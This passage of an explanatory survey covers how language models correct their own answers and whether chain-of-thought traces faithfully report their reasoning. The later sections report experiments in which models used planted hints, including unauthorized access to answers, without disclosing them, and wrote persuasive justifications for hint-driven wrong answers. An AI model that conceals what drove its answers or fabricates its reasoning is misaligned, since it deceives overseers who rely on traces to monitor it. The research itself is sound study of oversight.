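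1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model, given a different prompt, writes feedback on the answer. Examples in the prompt show it how to point to a specific fault and suggest a change.
3. The model writes a new answer, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, or until the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough.

In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, the model identified this as slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

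Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The conversation scores add up to 100% because they show how often judges preferred each version. If revision had made no difference, both would be about 50%, so the gain is smaller than it looks.

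Huang and colleagues traced some of the gain on the second task to the original prompt, which had not clearly told the model to use all the concepts. The model received that instruction only at the feedback stage. When they put it in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at its first attempt, compared with 67.0% after revision in the original experiment. Revising these better first attempts lowered the score to 75.1%.

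The method hardly helped with mathematics because the model rarely found its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases where the method failed on programs or mathematics. Bad feedback caused 94% of these failures, and the model misapplied good feedback in the other 6%.

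### Learning from a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) compares its method to the way people learn a complex task in a few tries by reflecting on their failures. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short lesson about what went wrong. All three can be language models. The actor's prompt for the next attempt includes the lesson. Shinn et al. call these stored lessons long-term memory, though the system usually keeps no more than three and the language model's parameters never change.

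They tested this on 134 household tasks in a text-only simulation. In one, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, took the mug to a second desk and tried to use the lamp from there, which did nothing. It then wrote a lesson saying that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on the first desk. On the second attempt it went to the first desk, again took the mug first, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The lesson helped by recording where the lamp was, even though its explanation of the failure was wrong.

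The system completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. A version that simply started again after each failure stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Both versions got some outside help, because the simulation signaled when a task was complete. A simple rule also ended any attempt that repeated the same action too often or took more than 30 actions.

Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The model wrote up to six tests for each program, and a computer ran them. On another set of Python problems, Reflexion solved slightly fewer than GPT-4 alone, 77.1% compared with 80.1%. The model's tests were less reliable on that set, where 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

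Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the written reflections separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

Reflection helped when tests showed what had failed, but it did harm without them because the model failed to identify correct programs and kept editing them. Each difference was only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but a larger study soon found the same thing.

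### Without the answer key

Huang and colleagues used the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer without outside information about whether the answer was right. They pointed out that some of the best-known results did not meet this definition. In Reflexion's question-answering experiments, for example, the system compared each answer with the correct one and tried again only if its answer was wrong.

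They repeated such experiments with and without the correct answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. GSM8K and CommonsenseQA are the tests of arithmetic and everyday knowledge from earlier sections, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Model and test | First answer | Retrying only wrong answers | Reviewing every answer, one round | Two rounds |
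|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Retrying only the wrong answers can raise a score without any reflection, and it can't lower one. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, two retries would have fixed half of its wrong answers. That would have raised its score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it scored with reflection.

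When the models had no access to the correct answers, self-correction never raised their scores and usually lowered them. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions in each of two tests and 100 in HotpotQA, so its smaller losses could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's drop on CommonsenseQA was too large to be due to chance.

A little algebra shows why reviewing is risky for a model that is usually right. Suppose a model first answers a share a of the questions correctly. In its review it fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Its new score is

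a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

which is higher than a only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At 95.5%, GPT-4 would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

People often find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, and we might expect the same of models, but it depends on the problem. In the Game of 24, anyone can check three equations much faster than they can find them, but the only way to check most word problems is to solve them again. A model that misread the question may well misread it again, since it has the same parameters and its first answer is now part of the prompt. Huang and colleagues also argue that a well-trained model's first answer is already about the best it can give to that question. Asking for a review adds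 no information about the problem, but it can push the model towards a different answer.

Outside feedback helps a model correct itself because it adds information. A model may be unable to see that its program fails on an empty list, but running the program on one will show the failure. Huang and colleagues cite work in which models corrected themselves successfully with the help of error messages, search engines and calculators. People use outside feedback too, and we credit reflection for catching many mistakes that we noticed because a sum didn't match the receipt or a colleague looked puzzled.

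Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the prompts were to blame. Asking a model to "find problems" with its answer implies that there are some. Asked where to find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose a field. When told to find problems with that answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to a tropical forest. When given a neutral prompt to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept its original choice.

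Liu and colleagues also set the model to choose the most probable token every time, which makes its decisions less random. With both changes, GPT-3.5's large loss on CommonsenseQA disappeared. But the best result was a rise from 75.92% to 76.49%, a very small gain for two extra responses per question. Their reply explains the worst losses in accuracy but gives little reason to ask a model to review its answers.

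### Training a model to correct itself

All of these results come from prompting models that had not been trained to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could help. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash competition mathematics problems and, after its first attempt at each, told it that there might be an error.

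At first, this made the model much worse. It solved 52.6% of the problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second, because it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and spoiled right answers on 15.8%. When the team fine-tuned the model on cases in which it had successfully corrected itself, as in STaR, its score still fell from 55.4% at the first attempt to 41.2% at the second, since it had seen only examples in which the first answer was wrong. When the team added examples in which both answers were right, the model learned to leave its answers nearly unchanged, and gained 0.4 points at the second attempt.

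Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons why fine-tuning failed. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model made different ones. The model could also do well on such examples by giving the best possible answer first and then repeating it, which is easier than learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the mistakes it currently makes, in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

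After this training the model could sometimes find its own mistakes. One problem asks for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, if n leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1, which gave 24 and the correct answer, 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on these problems by 15.6 points. The original model lost 11.2 points between attempts, while the trained model gained about 4, so most of the improvement came from eliminating the loss. Prompting had not achieved any gain without outside feedback at the time of answering. SCoRe did, though it used feedback from an answer key during training.

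### Mistakes in a model's own text

Failing to correct a mistake does not always mean that a model is unable to recognise it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes in two positions. In one condition, the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and the statement that the answer was 3 appeared as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as

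1 − (accuracy after its own mistake)/(accuracy after the user's mistake)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%.

The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. They often corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but left the same error in their own reply. Tsui notes that this resembles the human tendency to notice other people's biases more easily than our own, but traces the models' blind spot to their training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets of traces from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People usually correct a solution before they show it to anyone, so a model that learns from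 finished solutions rarely sees a mistake followed by a correction.

Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89% without training. This seems to work like "Let's think step by step", since the text most likely to follow "Wait" is a correction. But every answer in this test contained a mistake, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as "find problems" did in the snake example.

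The blind spot also matters less for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's mistakes. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So models probably can't recognize most of their natural mistakes, as Huang and colleagues had assumed.

Reasoning models recover from planted mistakes much more often. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, and the first model continued as though it had written everything itself. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal pay for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 continued by referring back to the rate given in the problem and correcting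 the figure to 1.2.

| Model | GSM8K score, no planted mistake | With a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

R1 is far larger than the others, so we can't tell from the table how much of its advantage comes from reasoning training. But QwQ did better than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 even though it is smaller than both. When another model had written the beginning, QwQ's score fell to 24.0%, apparently because it didn't switch to its usual self-questioning style. R1 still scored 87.0%. Planted mistakes like the overtime rate also directly contradict the question, so they are easier to spot than a mistake in the approach. As Silver and colleagues acknowledge, high scores on this test may overstate how well a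 model corrects the mistakes it makes on its own.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of self-correction. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent during this training, and calls this an "aha moment" that marks "a distinct change in reasoning patterns". In the paper's example, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After several lines of algebra it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again. The example breaks off after the model repeats the first step, so readers can't tell whether it had found anything new.

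The story attracted attention because it resembles human insight and suggests that reflection appeared without anyone teaching it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the second point by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 mathematics problems. Its answers already included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In response to a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The phrases also varied between model families, with "double-check" common in Qwen models and "think again" in Llama models, probably because their training data differed.

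Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training of many models in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026). In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage. After the second stage, which included reasoning traces, it appeared about four times per 1,000. Of the 14 models that did not use the word at first, 13 used it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

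They also examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 cases the word stayed almost absent. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a mathematics test and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. When the base model already used the word, reinforcement learning sometimes made it more frequent. In one OLMo-3 model, its frequency rose from about 5 to 17 per 1,000 tokens, then fell to 12.

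R1-Zero fits the second pattern, because its base model already wrote such phrases and reinforcement learning probably made them more common. That is a real effect of training, but more frequent use of the word "wait" is poor evidence that a model has discovered reflection. The word's absence doesn't show that a model never reconsiders, either. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce R1's training in which the model learned complex self-correction without using such human-sounding phrases.

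### Checking and backtracking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied the behaviors in models' traces rather than single words. They used identical reinforcement learning to train two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after training Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

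Before this training, Qwen was already more likely to check its results and to backtrack, meaning that it dropped an approach that wasn't working. It also more often set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues thought this explained the gap, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what already appears in some successful attempts. They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama on a set of example traces before the reinforcement learning:

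| Examples shown to Llama first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Traces with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen, or better |
| The same behaviours, but wrong solutions | The same as with correct solutions |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |

The filler gave Llama just as much room for extra computation, but it didn't help. The wrong solutions did help, so Llama must have learned a way of working from them rather than the answers. Llama could start from wrong solutions because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only correct ones. Reinforcement learning also strengthened checking and backtracking, and made the other two behaviours less common when Llama had learned all four together.

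This is better evidence for a human idea than most comparisons in this field, because the researchers added and removed the behaviours and measured the effect. Gandhi and colleagues say the four behaviours mirror how human experts solve problems, but the result can be explained without that comparison. Countdown rewards trying many combinations, and a player can check each one with simple arithmetic, so any program that tests and discards options should do well. The same behaviours might help less in a problem where checking an answer means solving the problem again.

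### How often reflection changes an answer

Reflection can be useful during training even if it doesn't improve the answer it appears in. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* took questions that had sometimes led R1-Zero to reflect, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. However, a model may reflect more when its reasoning is already going wrong, so this comparison could hide a benefit.

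Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether reflection responds to mistakes. They gave models two copies of the same partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar expression followed within two sentences. The measure was

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often the expression followed a mistake and F how often it followed correct steps. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that wrote "wait" after 84% of the mistakes and 50% of the correct steps would score about 1, and one that wrote it equally often after both would score 0. The OLMo-3 model in which "wait" had multiplied became better at telling mistakes from correct steps. But it also became readier to write the word in general, including when nothing was wrong.

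They also cite two results from 2025. Kang and colleagues found that what models write after reaching a first answer mostly confirms that answer. That text may still be useful, since even a perfect checker would confirm nine answers out of ten if nine were right. Wang and colleagues found that preventing models trained by reinforcement learning from writing words like "wait" reduced their accuracy only slightly. A model can check its work without such words. Early in its training on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked.

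## Reading the trace as a report of how the model reached its answer

A trace that is easy to follow, like the comments that Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote early in its training, can still misreport how the model reached its answer. Many researchers rely on traces anyway. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. It classified 217 of them as basing a method or a safety argument on the trace being an accurate account of the model's computation. These included 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

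### Faithful, plausible and correct

Barez and colleagues define a trace as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, though it can leave out minor details. They divide this definition into four conditions, which the table illustrates using a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm.

| Condition | What it requires | How a trace could fail |
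|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer at 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the steps | The model copies a wrong total of 32 from a hint and presents it as the sum of the sides |
| Completeness | The trace includes every important cause | The trace never mentions the hint |
| Soundness | The steps follow valid rules | The model gives the third side as 16 cm, then uses 13 without a correction |

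Barez and colleagues list soundness among the conditions that a faithful trace has to meet. This is an odd requirement because, as they concede, a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

A plausible trace convinces a reader. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. The trace is plausible but not faithful, even if the diagnosis is correct. A faithful trace can also lead to a wrong answer, as when a model working out 17 × 45 writes that 7 × 45 is 325 and therefore reaches 775.

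Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how closely faithfulness and correctness are related. For each step in a trace, they identified the earlier steps that it logically needs. They then estimated how much the model relied on those steps when it wrote the new one, D₂, and how much it relied on other parts of the trace, D₁. The unfaithful share is

D₁/(D₁ + D₂)

On mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, this share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. But because the measure takes the question as given, it would not detect whether a model had relied on a hint there.

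Readers can't easily spot an unfaithful trace from its text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on five labelled collections of traces. A language model that read only the text of Qwen3's traces scored 57.5% on average, where guessing would score 50%. A detector that used Qwen3's internal numbers scored 74.9%, which is still far from reliable.

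### The hint test

Researchers can't directly look up what determined a model's answer, so they often plant a cause and check whether the trace mentions it. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, but their traces never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The result closely resembles that of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, in which no shopper mentioned position.

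Later versions of the test usually give an answer away more directly:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those traces mention the hint.

If a model switches to the hinted option on 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, its score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them. Answers vary between runs even without a hint. If 4 of the 40 would have switched anyway, and their traces don't mention the hint, a fairer score is 10/36, or about 28%.

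Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave this test to two reasoning models. Some hints said that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, while others put the answer in made-up metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Other hints were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. When the models used this type of hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

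The traces that left out the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space. When the team trained the model with outcome-based reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems, it began to mention hints more often, but its scores for doing so levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

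In another experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. For example, one question asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long case for fish and never mentioned the hint.

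### Cutting and altering the trace

Researchers can also alter a trace to test whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the answer was the same wherever they cut, the reasoning was probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the conclusion was already certain.

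They summarised the results in a score:

A = ∫ (1 − m(t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

Here m(t) is how often the model's answer when given a fraction t of the trace matches its answer when given the whole trace. A score of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

They also inserted mistakes into the trace and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20%. The model then worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

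| Questions | Score, trace cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, Ling and colleagues' collection of algebra problems, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with under 10% on the school science questions. On LogiQA the trace changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model's answer can depend on the trace even when the trace helps little. Larger models often relied on their traces less than smaller ones, probably because they could answer more of the questions without them.

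These tests show whether the answer depends on the trace, but a trace that determines the answer can still leave out a hint. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have corrected the planted mistake, as DeepSeek-R1 usually did in Silver and colleagues' experiment.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of such a change more closely. They had OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step. In 111 + 435, for example, the trace first reaches 511 and then adds 30. The researchers changed the 511 to 611 in the second calculation, so a model that relied on the text should have written 641. On average, such changes carried through to the next result only 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the total, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave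 the original.

The researchers then let the model continue writing after each change and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 13%, it gave the right answer despite the wrong steps, and in 10% it invented a step that led back to the right answer, such as 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325. In 3%, it followed the error to a wrong answer.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the test was changing how the model used its trace. They altered the model's internal numbers one layer at a time instead of editing the text. Changes in the middle layers often carried through to the next result, but changes in the first few layers mostly did not. One explanation is that the early layers detect that something is wrong, and the model then relies on other information. If so, a model might normally use a step and stop using it only when a researcher tampers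 with it, and tests that edit the text would underestimate how much the trace matters.

### Questions without hints

Both kinds of test give the model artificial inputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary questions and asked each one in both directions. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The answers should be no and yes, because the river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina.

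Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and no to the second 126 times. In the printed example, it answered the first by comparing hemispheres and the second by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might be convincing on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards no and generated reasons to fit that answer.

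The researchers gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and had each model answer every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, in a way that would explain its wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on.

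These rates can't be compared directly with the hint test results, which look far worse. The hint test counts only answers that the hint changed, while R1's 0.37% is a share of all pairs, most of which probably involved no strong bias. The method behind these rates would also miss traces that misreport how the model reached a correct answer.

The models may sometimes have recalled different facts when the wording changed. For a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which is harder to explain by faulty recall. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly detect a model's bias in its internal numbers before it had written any reasoning. But the rates of unfaithful pairs depend considerably on the choice of questions. In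 earlier versions of the study, before the team removed more of the ambiguous pairs, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

The same study examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any larger n. That is the right answer, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as unfaithful. But apart from the claim about careful examination, the trace might accurately show how the model reached its answer, by a lucky guess.

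### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the experiments above, researchers mostly inferred what happened inside a model from its answers. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead traced which of the model's internal features contributed to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe two cases from this work.

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined features that calculated the sum with others that worked like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

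The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation is more like the shoppers' than like thinking aloud, though people often cite it as an example of an unfaithful chain of thought. Ericsson and Simon would not have expected an accurate account from a person who did the sum automatically, either. An outsider who knew only how schools teach addition would have given the same account as the model, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test it would not have been evidence of introspection even if it had been true.

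In the other case, the trace came before the answer. The model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. Its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get that value. Someone reading only the trace would have thought that the model had calculated the cosine and that the result happened to confirm the hint.

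### Answers that settle early

Two studies from 2026 asked when a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and used three methods to predict the final answer:

- A probe, a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal numbers.
- Forced answering, in which the model had to choose an option immediately.
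- A second language model that read the trace so far and said whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start of the trace, and the reader matched them only later. The model seemed to have settled on its answer while still writing as though working it out, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved at similar rates.

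The researchers measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy rose during the trace with how quickly the reader's did. A difference close to 0 means that the answer becomes clear from the trace about as fast as the model forms it. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast between the two sets of questions. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

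The study also found that the model backtracked or announced a realisation, as with "aha", almost only in responses where the probe had detected a large change in the expected answer. But the results were inconsistent on whether the words and the change came at the same point in the trace.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from three other models after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. The confidence after sentence i is pᵢ, so the contribution of that sentence is

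Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In most traces, a single sentence made far more difference than any other. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the point of the largest jump the commitment boundary. On average it came near the middle of the trace, but its position varied by model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

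They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the first condition also removed everything after the boundary, where the model might have repaired the damage, while the second left the whole first part intact.

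Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer, even though it often contains doubts and rechecks. That seems roughly right, but altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The later sentences may also be genuine checks. The text before the boundary clearly mattered, and it sometimes included confident guesses that the model later abandoned. The researchers excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace, so their results are weak evidence about easy questions.

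### Disagreements over the hint test

Results from the hint test depend on who marks the traces and how. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which scored from 39.7% to 89.9%. When Young marked the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall score varied by 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between markers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies of the same model also disagree. Chen and colleagues found that R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time, but Chua and Evans, whom Barez and colleagues cite, found 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

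In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint, such as "professor", in both the trace and the answer that users see. These are the results for 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
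| Trace doesn't mention it | 48 | 1,236 |

The first row adds up to 9,222 traces that mentioned the hint, or 87.8%. Only 3,450 answers, or 32.8%, mentioned it, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of the mentions in the traces.

The 87.8% is probably too high as a measure of faithfulness. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. A trace can also mention a professor's opinion without showing that the opinion decided the answer. The count also includes responses in which the model might have chosen the same wrong option without the hint.

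Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a network carries out many computations in parallel and no short text can describe them all. They ran the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. But many of the same traces passed other tests. In one, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model.

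They also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For one model and the hint about a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was nearly 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the single traces had merely been incomplete. But a user normally sees one trace, and if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 traces would still be 89%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

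Their argument about causes is stronger. They found that a hint can influence the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for option C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C, even though the trace omits the opinion that prompted them. Whether such a trace is unfaithful depends partly on whether faithfulness requires completeness, as Barez and colleagues think it does. An omitted cause could matter just as much as a false one to someone who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment.

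### When a model needs its trace

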